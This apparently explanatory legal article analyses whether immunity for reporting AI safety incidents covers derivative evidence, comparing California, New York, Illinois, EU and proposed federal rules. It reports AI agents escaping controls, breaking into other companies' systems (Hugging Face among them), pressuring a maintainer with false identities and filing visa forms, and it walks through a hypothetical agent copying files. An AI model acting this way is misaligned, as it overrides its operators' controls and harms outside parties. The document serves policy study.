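# Legal immunity for reporting AI safety incidents, and whether it covers derivative evidence

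## What can a rule protect when someone reports an AI safety incident?

Legal immunity for reporting AI safety incidents protects a person or company from some legal consequence when they tell the authorities about dangerous behaviour by an AI system. Legislators usually offer it as a safe harbour, a rule that spares someone a stated legal consequence if they meet stated conditions, such as reporting promptly. Governments want to hear about incidents early, but the people who know most about an incident often have the most to lose by describing it. A developer's report can give a regulator grounds for a fine and an injured company the basis for a lawsuit.

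Some safe harbours keep only the report itself out of evidence, while others also cover derivative evidence, meaning the evidence and leads that investigators obtain by following up what the reporter told them. The difference matters greatly to a company whose two-page report points to a damaging log file, because a safe harbour that covers only the report does not keep the log out of evidence.

### Incidents, near misses and reporters

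American statutes and bills have no common definition of an AI safety incident. They usually call an event that a developer must report a "critical safety incident", but each legislature defines the term differently. The closest thing to a shared federal vocabulary is a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) jointly issued the practices on October 16, 2026. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because a recent executive order told federal bodies to do so in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

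A law-firm summary in the National Law Review (2026) gives the agencies' definitions. An "SI control incident" happens when one or more agents take significant actions without instruction and compromise the policies or controls the operator used to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The policies can be implicit. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

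"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

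Neither definition requires harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions in the real world. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, uses the episode to argue for near-miss reporting, but on the agencies' wording it looks more like a full incident that happened to do no damage. A near miss would be closer to an agent that tried to contact the maintainer and ran into a blocked connection. The City of San José, by contrast, defines AI incidents by harm, which can be as small as a minor and easily remedied expense, and has a separate category for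 "near harm". Definitions matter for immunity because outsiders may never learn of a near miss unless the developer volunteers it, so the public loses most when someone is too afraid to report one.

The reporter can be a developer, one of its employees, an outside researcher or an injured party. Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, requires developers to report significant incidents and creates confidential channels for employees, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Another Illinois bill, HB 4705 (the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*), would have the attorney general set up a way for any member of the public to report incidents.

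Protection also depends on what counts as a report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formal notice to a designated authority, and information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Under the October practices, which call for both, organisations should first make any legally required reports, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. They should also notify the parties whose systems the agent compromised. A safe harbour for "reports" might cover only the legally required ones.

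### What a reporter stands to lose

Six consequences come up repeatedly, and they come from different people. These include a penalty from a regulator, criminal charges from a prosecutor, and a lawsuit for damages from an injured party. In *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Schweikert (2026) reported that SB 315, as passed, lets the Illinois attorney general seek a penalty of up to $3 million. Schweikert also reported an amendment under which the bill gives private citizens no right to sue, but a plaintiff can bring an ordinary negligence claim without a right created by the bill.

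Newspapers, competitors or customers may also obtain a report through a public-records request, and its publication can damage a company even if no court finds the company at fault. A company that hands over its lawyers' analysis of an incident may lose privilege over that analysis, and with it the right to withhold it from a plaintiff later. An employee who reports an incident may lose their job.

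A rule that protects against one consequence of reporting often doesn't protect against the others. For example, a regulator's promise not to fine a company does not by itself prevent a plaintiff from suing it. A ban on retaliation protects the employee who reported the incident, but not the employer.

### From the act of reporting to the event itself

Suppose an agent in a training run gets out onto the internet and copies files from another company's server. The developer sends a regulator a two-page report with the date, the model, what the agent did and how staff stopped it. The regulator then asks for that night's network logs, which show that someone used a particular engineer's account to switch off an outbound filter. The regulator asks for the engineer's messages and finds one in which the engineer told a colleague that the filter keeps breaking the run and will stay off until Monday.

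A legislature could protect the developer at any of five widths.

| What the rule protects | What it forbids | What the regulator can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The act of reporting | Punishing someone for having reported | The report, the logs and the message |
| The report | Using the document or statement against the reporter | The logs, the message, and witnesses to the same facts |
| The information in the report | Using what the report conveyed, even through an official who read it | The logs and the message, in most versions |
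| Evidence derived from the report | Using anything found because of the report | Evidence from a source that owes nothing to the report |
| The event itself | Any penalty for the event | Nothing, so far as that event goes |

Use immunity bars the use of the report or statement itself against the reporter. In the example, it keeps the two pages out of evidence but not the engineer's message. Derivative-use immunity bars the use of evidence found, directly or indirectly, because of the report. It covers the logs and also the message, which is two steps removed from the report. Lawyers call the causal link that makes such evidence unusable "taint." The government can still use the same evidence if it comes from an independent source, meaning one that does not depend on the protected disclosure. If the company that lost the files had already traced the intrusion and complained to the regulator,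 and the regulator had asked for the logs because of that complaint, derivative-use immunity would not keep the logs out.

Transactional immunity protects the person who reports an event from any penalty for it, whatever the source of the evidence, so the victim's complaint would make no difference. American lawyers often say "use immunity" when they mean use and derivative-use immunity together, the combination the Supreme Court accepted for compelled testimony in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). For incident reports, it is safer to distinguish the two, because a drafter can easily include use immunity and leave out derivative-use immunity.

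The phrase "information in the report", in the middle row of the table, is ambiguous. It can mean the statements in the report or the underlying facts. On the first reading, the regulator cannot rely on the report's statement that the agent copied files, but can still prove the copying from the server. On the second, nobody could prove it at all, so a rule that looks modest would come close to transactional immunity. Courts generally take the narrower view with privilege, which protects a communication but not the underlying facts.

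Privilege is a right to withhold a communication or document from disclosure or from use in evidence, such as a client's confidential request to a lawyer for legal advice. Confidentiality is weaker. It requires whoever receives the report to keep it from others, so it may stop the regulator from giving the two pages to a journalist but leave the regulator free to act on them. Waiver is the loss of a privilege, usually because the holder has disclosed the protected material. The October practices create an obvious risk of waiver because the agencies want organisations to write after-action reports and to share timelines and transcripts with the responders of affected companies. The National Law Review summary points out that the document does not address privilege, and advises organisations to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate.

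A sole-purpose record is one that someone creates only to prepare or submit a required report, such as a draft of the two pages. A pre-existing record is one that would exist even if no one had reported the incident, such as the network logs or the engineer's message. A legislature can protect sole-purpose records without protecting pre-existing ones.

All of these immunities belong to the reporter. In the example, the developer reported, not the engineer, so a rule that keeps the logs out of a case against the developer may still let a prosecutor use them against the engineer, unless the rule also covers employees.

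### Shields against liability for harm

Several American proposals would limit AI developers' liability for harm, and this protection is also called a safe harbour or immunity. Developers would qualify by publishing documents or meeting a standard. Reporting an incident plays little or no part in whether they qualify.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in the U.S. Congress as *S. 2081* (2025). Under the bill, a developer would be immune from civil liability for errors its product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In exchange, the developer would publish a model card (a technical description of the product's training data, tests, limits and safeguards) and a model specification (a statement of how it should behave), and would tell professionals about known failure modes. The immunity would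 not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and Lummis says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). AIP's tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists the bill's introduction in June 2025 as the only action.

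One provision of the RISE Act comes close to rewarding disclosure. A developer that discovers a new and material failure mode has 30 days to update its documents, and it loses its immunity if failing to do so causes harm. Updating preserves the developer's immunity from certain claims, but the bill's immunity section does not limit how a regulator, or a plaintiff whose claim falls outside the immunity, may use the updated model card as evidence.

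The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) is broader. It would shield the developer of a frontier model (one that took more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million in computing to train) from liability for "critical harms" that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report at release. It could also qualify by committing to the EU's requirements for general-purpose AI or by letting a federal agency test its models under an agreement. A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Oddly, the shield would therefore cover a billion-dollar disaster but not a ten-million-dollar one. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land (2026).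 The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

SB 3444 requires the safety protocol to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm and respond to it. But the developer has to follow the protocol only before release, and no condition requires it to report an incident. A company could meet every condition, discover an incident the following month and tell nobody, and the shield would still apply unless a court found that its silence had recklessly caused the harm. The shield would generally not apply to a company that had skipped its transparency report, even if it reported an incident within the hour.

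Certification schemes similarly give a developer some legal protection if it passes an outside assessment. An early version of California's SB 813 offered a "certification shield", which the law firm Pillsbury described as an affirmative defence to certain civil claims. That version stalled, but in October 2025 Fathom, the non-profit behind the idea, was planning to bring it back in California and other states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much-changed SB 813, without the shield, on September 9, 2026. Under the chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

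A liability shield removes the claim, so it hardly matters where the evidence came from. Unless it is transactional, an immunity for reporting leaves the claim in place and limits the evidence someone may use to prove it. How much it protects therefore depends heavily on whether it covers derivative evidence.

### Why the derived evidence matters most

An incident report is usually short. The October practices suggest that a voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Such a report may embarrass the developer, but it rarely settles whether the developer was careless. To show that, an investigator needs to know who switched off the filter, what they knew, and whether anyone had warned them.

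Developers who follow the federal practices will have extensive records that answer those questions. The agencies recommend time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs sufficient to reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning, along with network logs and records of the actions that the controls rejected. They also recommend that operators document the decision to restart and the risk they accepted. These are sensible engineering practices, and the resulting records would also give a plaintiff a fairly complete file. Bare use immunity removes only the two-page report from that file, and the regulator can still use the report to work out which night's records to examine.

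One could object that investigators would often find the records anyway, so protecting them gives the reporter a windfall. This objection has some merit. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party. The writer is an executive at a security company and has an interest in the subject, but an outside party may still have its own logs, which the agent did not write and the developer does not control.

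It is harder to say whether those logs are an independent source. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, according to the same article. If Australian officials had already noticed something, their logs are independent of the notice. If they searched their systems only because OpenAI notified them, they found the evidence through the disclosure, even though the logs already existed on servers that weren't OpenAI's. A rule that exempts all pre-existing records from protection would still let a regulator use those logs against OpenAI. The regulator might have to show that someone would have searched the systems anyway if the rule instead barred everything found through a report.

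## What protection does a developer that reports an incident have today?

A developer that reports an AI incident today gets some confidentiality but almost no immunity. California and the EU already require some reports, Illinois has enacted a reporting law, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The California, New York and EU rules don't stop a regulator from using a report against the developer that filed it, or from using it to find the underlying logs and messages.

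| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty for failing to report | Bar on using the report or derivative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

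### California

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than 10^26 computational operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
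- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

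The agent that copied another company's files hurt nobody, so only the fourth category, which requires deception, could apply. It probably doesn't, because an engineer had switched off the outbound filter, and an agent can get past a disabled filter without deceiving anyone. The developer would therefore probably have no duty to report under SB 53.

If an incident qualifies, the developer must give its date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. To explain why the incident qualifies, the developer may have to write that it lost control of a model and that someone was injured as a result. American rules of evidence generally let a party introduce its opponent's own statements, so a plaintiff could show that statement to a jury.

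The statute exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor can't get the state's copy through a records request. This confidentiality falls well short of immunity. The Public Records Act doesn't affect litigants' ordinary rights to obtain evidence from each other, so a plaintiff can still demand the developer's own copy.

SB 53 also lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The provision doesn't require them to consider the developer's exposure to a lawsuit or prosecution. The attorney general is also the official who can sue for penalties under the law, and no provision separates the people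 who receive reports from the people who bring cases.

The public-records exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident", so it may not cover a voluntary report of a near miss or of an incident below the threshold. General exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, might still apply. But confidentiality would be less certain for a voluntary report than for a required one, which seems counterproductive if the state wants early warnings.

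One clause in SB 53 resembles a safe harbour. The statute prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This helps a developer whose first account turns out to be mistaken. The developer may also file an amended report when it learns more. Neither provision limits the use of an accurate report, and a plaintiff who obtains the original and amended reports can compare them.

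The pressure to report is also modest. All frontier developers have a duty to report, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face a civil penalty for failing to do so. An injured company might claim damages far larger than the $1 million penalty, so a large developer that thought only about money might prefer to stay quiet and risk the fine.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The act applies to large frontier developers and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, the attorney general enforces it.

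The most important difference for a developer reporting an incident is New York's shorter deadline. Three days after an incident, a developer may know that an agent reached the internet but not how. Its report will contain guesses, and some will be wrong or concede too much. That developer needs use immunity more than one with 15 days to investigate, but the New York act does not provide it. New York's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold some records from the public, including trade secrets and certain law-enforcement files, but those exemptions don't stop a regulator from using a report it already has.

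Illinois's SB 315 also makes some reports compulsory, with a penalty of up to $3 million and no private right to sue. The lack of a private right to sue might give a developer some comfort, but it applies equally to a developer that does not report. It also would not by itself stop a plaintiff in a negligence case from asking for the report.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties, and the one that matters for frontier developers is in Article 55, which covers providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models). These providers must document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

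A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list is broader than California's. A model that damages a company's servers could cause a serious incident without injuring anybody.

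The Code of Practice, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. While the incident continues, the company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

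These reports are much more detailed than the short and plain statement California requires. The Code asks for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. In the running example, a developer couldn't honestly explain the root cause without mentioning that someone had switched off the filter, so the report itself would contain a fact that a regulator would otherwise have to find in the logs. Bare use immunity would therefore protect a developer more in the EU than in California, but the EU hasn't adopted it.

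The EU does offer confidentiality. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It still allows authorities to exchange information with each other, and it preserves any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. It also doesn't prevent the Commission from opening a case based on a report, in which it can demand documents, including the logs.

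The second duty, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers must report incidents to national market surveillance authorities within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so this duty has little practical effect yet.

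Article 73 is still useful for comparison because it deals with evidence directly. A provider must investigate the incident, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It may file an incomplete first report and finish it later. The drafters wanted authorities to get both the report and the evidence it leads to, which is close to the opposite of derivative-use immunity.

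A provider that reports an infringement may get a smaller fine under the EU AI Act. When national authorities set fines under Article 99, they consider whether the company notified them of the infringement. The article on the Commission's fines for general-purpose models does not list this factor, but the Commission must consider proportionality and could presumably take a prompt report into account. In either case the reduction is discretionary, and the authority can use everything it has learned to prove the infringement.

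### Federal law in the United States

No federal statute generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Some incidents fall under other disclosure rules. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people about breaches of certain personal data, and federal laws add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance.

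A developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody's data leaked and no investors or consumers were harmed. If it does disclose, it gives up a good deal, including confidentiality if it uses a securities filing, which is public from the start.

However, a developer that doesn't report an incident also faces legal risks. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that misrepresents its safety by concealing known weaknesses. The Justice Department could also use fraud or computer-crime statutes and argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. Failing to report an incident may therefore worsen the legal position of a developer that has published reassuring claims about its safeguards.

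Under its Corporate Enforcement Policy, as revised in 2025, the Justice Department's Criminal Division will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company has to come forward before there is an imminent threat that the misconduct will be discovered.

This policy can protect a company from being charged, but it requires the company to produce derivative evidence. Full cooperation includes giving prosecutors the relevant documents and the facts about the individuals involved. In the running example, the developer would hand over the engineer's message, and prosecutors could use it against the engineer. Companies also can't enforce the policy in court, and it doesn't protect them from civil regulators or plaintiffs.

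### How the duties worked in 2026

The best-known test came in July, when OpenAI's agents got past internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI notified the EU, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold. Both outcomes fit the wording of the rules. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. California's first two categories of reportable incident require death or bodily injury, and the third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe.

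The fourth category came closest to covering the incident. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls, but California's test requires that the model used deception against its developer and that the behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents capable of an unsupervised attack on a major AI company arguably met the second condition. The first is harder to establish, since an agent can exploit a technical weakness without misleading anybody. It is also unclear whether the exception for tests designed to bring out deceptive behaviour would apply, because the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

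If California's threshold excludes this incident, it will exclude many others. The state would then have to rely on voluntary reports of events that its legislators would surely want to know about, and SB 53 gives developers little reason to file such reports.

Hugging Face found and disclosed the attack in July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Anything Hugging Face recorded in that time came from an independent source, so even a broad derivative-use immunity for OpenAI's report would have left that evidence available. Such immunity could have mattered more for OpenAI's internal logs and messages, which investigators would have had more difficulty finding without OpenAI's help.

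Other disclosures took longer. CNA reports that OpenAI and other companies disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. For example, the notice that reached Australia came 84 days after a breach, almost ten weeks after California's 15-day deadline would have passed if that deadline had applied and run from the day of the breach. The deadline probably didn't, and in any case SB 53 and the Code of Practice set deadlines for reports to California and EU authorities, not for telling another country's government that an agent has got into a system there.

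The record doesn't establish that fear of liability caused these delays. A developer may not know for weeks that an agent has done anything wrong, and a developer with no legal duty to report may have given reporting low priority. Immunity would help with late detection only if it encouraged companies to look harder for incidents.

Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It also reported that its models had filed visa forms, which became the first case for the White House's new AI task force, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The visa forms show that the state thresholds poorly fit agents that act in the world. A model that submits an application to a government office may create a serious problem for that office, and possibly a legal one for its developer, without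 injuring anyone or causing close to $1 billion in damage.

### The federal government asks for reports

President Trump set up the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, around the end of September 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. In mid-October its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They demanded prompt disclosure, but no new law accompanied the warning. The task force also did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

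At that meeting the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on subjects including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, is responsible for building a reporting system for AI developers. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and other problems. It would cover a broader range of events than SB 53 does, including many that harmed nobody.

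Michael's system could eventually change a developer's position in California too. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead. A developer that made this choice and failed to meet the standard would violate California law, even if the federal document was only guidance. But California's rule would not turn a federal promise of leniency into immunity under state law, because the rule concerns the duty to report, and a developer can fully meet that duty and still face a claim over the incident.

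The Justice Department has set up its own task force, under a memorandum dated October 13 and announced on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, recommend priorities, and develop guidance on prosecutions and on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures. On request, prosecutors must notify it when they want to open an AI-related investigation and before they seek charges.

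Prosecutors could one day use that guidance to decide how much credit to give a developer for reporting. For now, the memorandum improves coordination among the people who might use a report, so a disclosure to one part of the department could reach another more easily. As Bracewell describes it, the memorandum contains no promise to those who report incidents.

### Who would get relief from liability?

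The Super Intelligence Force met again on November 12 and this time discussed relief from legal consequences. Press accounts disagree about who would receive that relief.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article relaying a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed administration official who told Bloomberg that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. The aim was reportedly to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. The official argued that the standards agencies use when responding to such incidents may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing important information.

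Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force is encouraging regulators not to take enforcement action against companies that suffer a cyberattack because AI overwhelmed their defences. He quotes a passage about "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place".

A third account, from CNA, treats developer reporting and legal protection as separate subjects. It cites an administration statement that Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. The task force also discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) likewise describes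 the discussion as one about reports from critical sectors.

The second reading is more convincing. The words Geller quotes are about defences that used to be good enough, which describes an organisation that an AI system attacked and would be an odd description of the developer whose agent carried out the attack. The administration's statement also connects freedom from legal consequences with infrastructure providers, and reporting standards with developers. Even the official's complaint to Bloomberg about outdated standards fits victims better, since regulators often ask whether a breached company had taken reasonable precautions.

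The accounts may be compatible. An AI company can be a victim, as Hugging Face was in July, and the official in Bloomberg's report may have had such companies in mind. In that case, the relief would cover Hugging Face for its weak defences but not OpenAI for letting its agents out. Until an agency makes the relief formal policy, a developer whose own model caused an incident would be unwise to rely on it.

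### What the recommendation cannot do

If the broader reading is right, the recommendation covers developers. A federal regulator that followed it would then give a developer something like transactional immunity for a year, but only in dealings with that agency.

The regulator could also change its mind. A recommendation to use discretion does not change the underlying law, and federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty. A developer that reported an incident in December 2026 could face a case over it in 2029, based on its own disclosure, unless the agency had made a more lasting commitment. Companies that rely on informal assurances from officials struggle to enforce them in court.

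This is a practical worry because FTC chair Andrew Ferguson helps to lead the task force and attended the November meeting. Days after AI companies signed a safety accord with Trump in September, the FTC laid the groundwork for legal action over the safety of their products, according to Shorouk News. Ferguson could make the recommendation meaningful by announcing how the FTC will treat companies that report. Until he does, a developer has to guess whether the agency will give it credit for cooperating or use its report as evidence against it.

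State officials don't take instructions from the Justice Department's new task force, so California's attorney general could still seek a penalty under SB 53 or bring a consumer-protection case. Congress could override state law by statute, and the federal government can ask a court to strike a state law down. The task force has absorbed a unit that the department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. But a state law stays in force until such a challenge succeeds, so a federal recommendation of leniency would not suspend it.

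The task force has no authority over private plaintiffs or the courts either. The company whose files the agent copied could sue the developer for negligence, demand the report and the logs, and ask the judge to admit them. A defendant that had itself been attacked could cite the task force's view that reasonable defences had become inadequate almost overnight. This might persuade a court that the defendant had not been careless, but the court wouldn't have to accept it.

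A developer that reports because of the recommendation could therefore end up worse off. It would gain some temporary leniency from federal agencies, but it would also create a document that states and plaintiffs can use without restriction. A 2015 federal statute that was due to expire in December 2026 gives some protection to companies that share certain technical information about cyber threats, but a general account of what an agent did is a different kind of disclosure.

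There is no clear sign yet that any agency has turned the recommendation into policy. Representatives of the AI companies met administration officials in December and agreed on steps to carry out the September accord. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, iDNES.cz (2026) reports, and they want an independent committee to first meet by January 31, 2027. The committee will assess whether the companies are keeping to the accord.

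Those teams and auditors will probably write a lot about incidents, including near misses that are never reported. Most of what they write will be pre-existing records. The accord is voluntary and can't create an evidentiary privilege, so developers are about to produce more evidence that a regulator or plaintiff would want, with no new protection for it.

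## What would the reporting bills before Congress protect?

Of the three federal proposals on AI incident reporting, only H.R. 9477, the U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would limit how an incident report can be used. It would keep a developer's report and its drafts out of court, but a company suing for damages could still get the developer's network logs. It is unclear whether a regulator could use logs it found because of the report, since that depends on how a court reads one clause. The incident-reporting sections of the other two proposals, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, put no limit on use.

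### What H.R. 9477 would make developers report

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in June 2026. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on June 25, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Two California Democrats signed on in August. PolicyRisk's summary page, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists them and records no votes. The bill will die if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though Moran could reintroduce it.

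The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covers. A covered developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a "reportable activity" had occurred. Reportable activities include a model's attempts to deceive its operators, get around safeguards or "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". The developer in the running example would therefore have to report, although it probably has no such duty under California's SB 53.

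The report must include any known "safeguard failure" and other information about causes, so a developer that knew about the disabled outbound filter would have to report it.

The bill also covers near misses, but only those in which luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. The developer might have to report if the other company's firewall stopped the agent, but the near-miss clause wouldn't apply if the developer's own backup filter did. A developer that files a near-miss report therefore concedes that its own safeguards didn't prevent the harm, and someone injured in a later incident would want to quote that concession against it.

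### The report and its drafts

According to PolicyRisk's summary, nobody could use materials in a case against the developer if they were created only to prepare a report, and the Secretary could issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The summary is accurate, but it omits a separate bar on government use and an exception for independent information, which are the two provisions that matter most for derivative evidence.

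The bar on evidence covers the report and any communication or material "created for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting such a report". Nobody may introduce these records or otherwise use them in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer. Nobody may demand them in discovery either, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. A plaintiff couldn't show a jury the two-page report or obtain the earlier draft in which a manager had crossed out a sentence.

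The "sole purpose" test is hard to meet. After an incident, engineers usually write a timeline to help them fix the fault, and the lawyers then copy from it. Because the timeline serves two purposes, the bill wouldn't protect it. The after-action reports that the October federal practices recommend would have the same problem.

Even a genuine draft could fail the test if the developer also has to report to California or the EU and writes one account for all recipients. H.R. 9477 does not override state reporting laws, so some developers would have to report the same incident twice. The bar covers only a report "submitted under this section", not the copy sent to California, so the state's attorney general could use that copy. A developer could have separate people write the federal report from scratch, but that would duplicate the work in the week when its staff were busiest.

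The bar also applies only in cases against "the covered model developer that submitted the report". It wouldn't stop a prosecutor from using the report against the engineer. In a lawsuit against a customer that ran the agent, a court might well let the plaintiff demand the report from the developer.

### Existing logs and the leads in a report

The bar on evidence doesn't cover the network logs or the engineer's message, because nobody created them to prepare a report. A plaintiff could demand both and show them to a jury.

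The bill does make it harder for a plaintiff to learn that those records matter, because it exempts the report from the federal Freedom of Information Act and state public-records laws. But the Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee heads about any report of an imminent or ongoing serious risk within 48 hours, and someone might talk to a journalist. If the plaintiff then asked for that night's logs, the developer could object that the plaintiff was "otherwise" using the report in the case. The objection wouldn't achieve much, because the plaintiff could withdraw the request and ask for all outbound traffic logs for the month.

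The bar on government use is wider in one respect, because it covers the information submitted as well as the document that contains it. No federal, state or local government may use "information submitted under this section" to regulate the developer "or to bring an enforcement action against" it.

Suppose a state regulator reads the report, asks for the logs, finds the engineer's message and seeks a penalty. The developer would argue that the regulator had used the submitted information to bring its case, because it would have had no case without the report. The regulator would answer that it was relying on the logs and the message, and had used the report only to decide where to look.

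Under one of the bill's exceptions, the restrictions don't affect liability that "can be established on the basis of information obtained independently of the report". This supports the developer's side of the dispute, because there would be little reason to preserve cases built on independent information if the bill already let regulators build cases on leads from a report.

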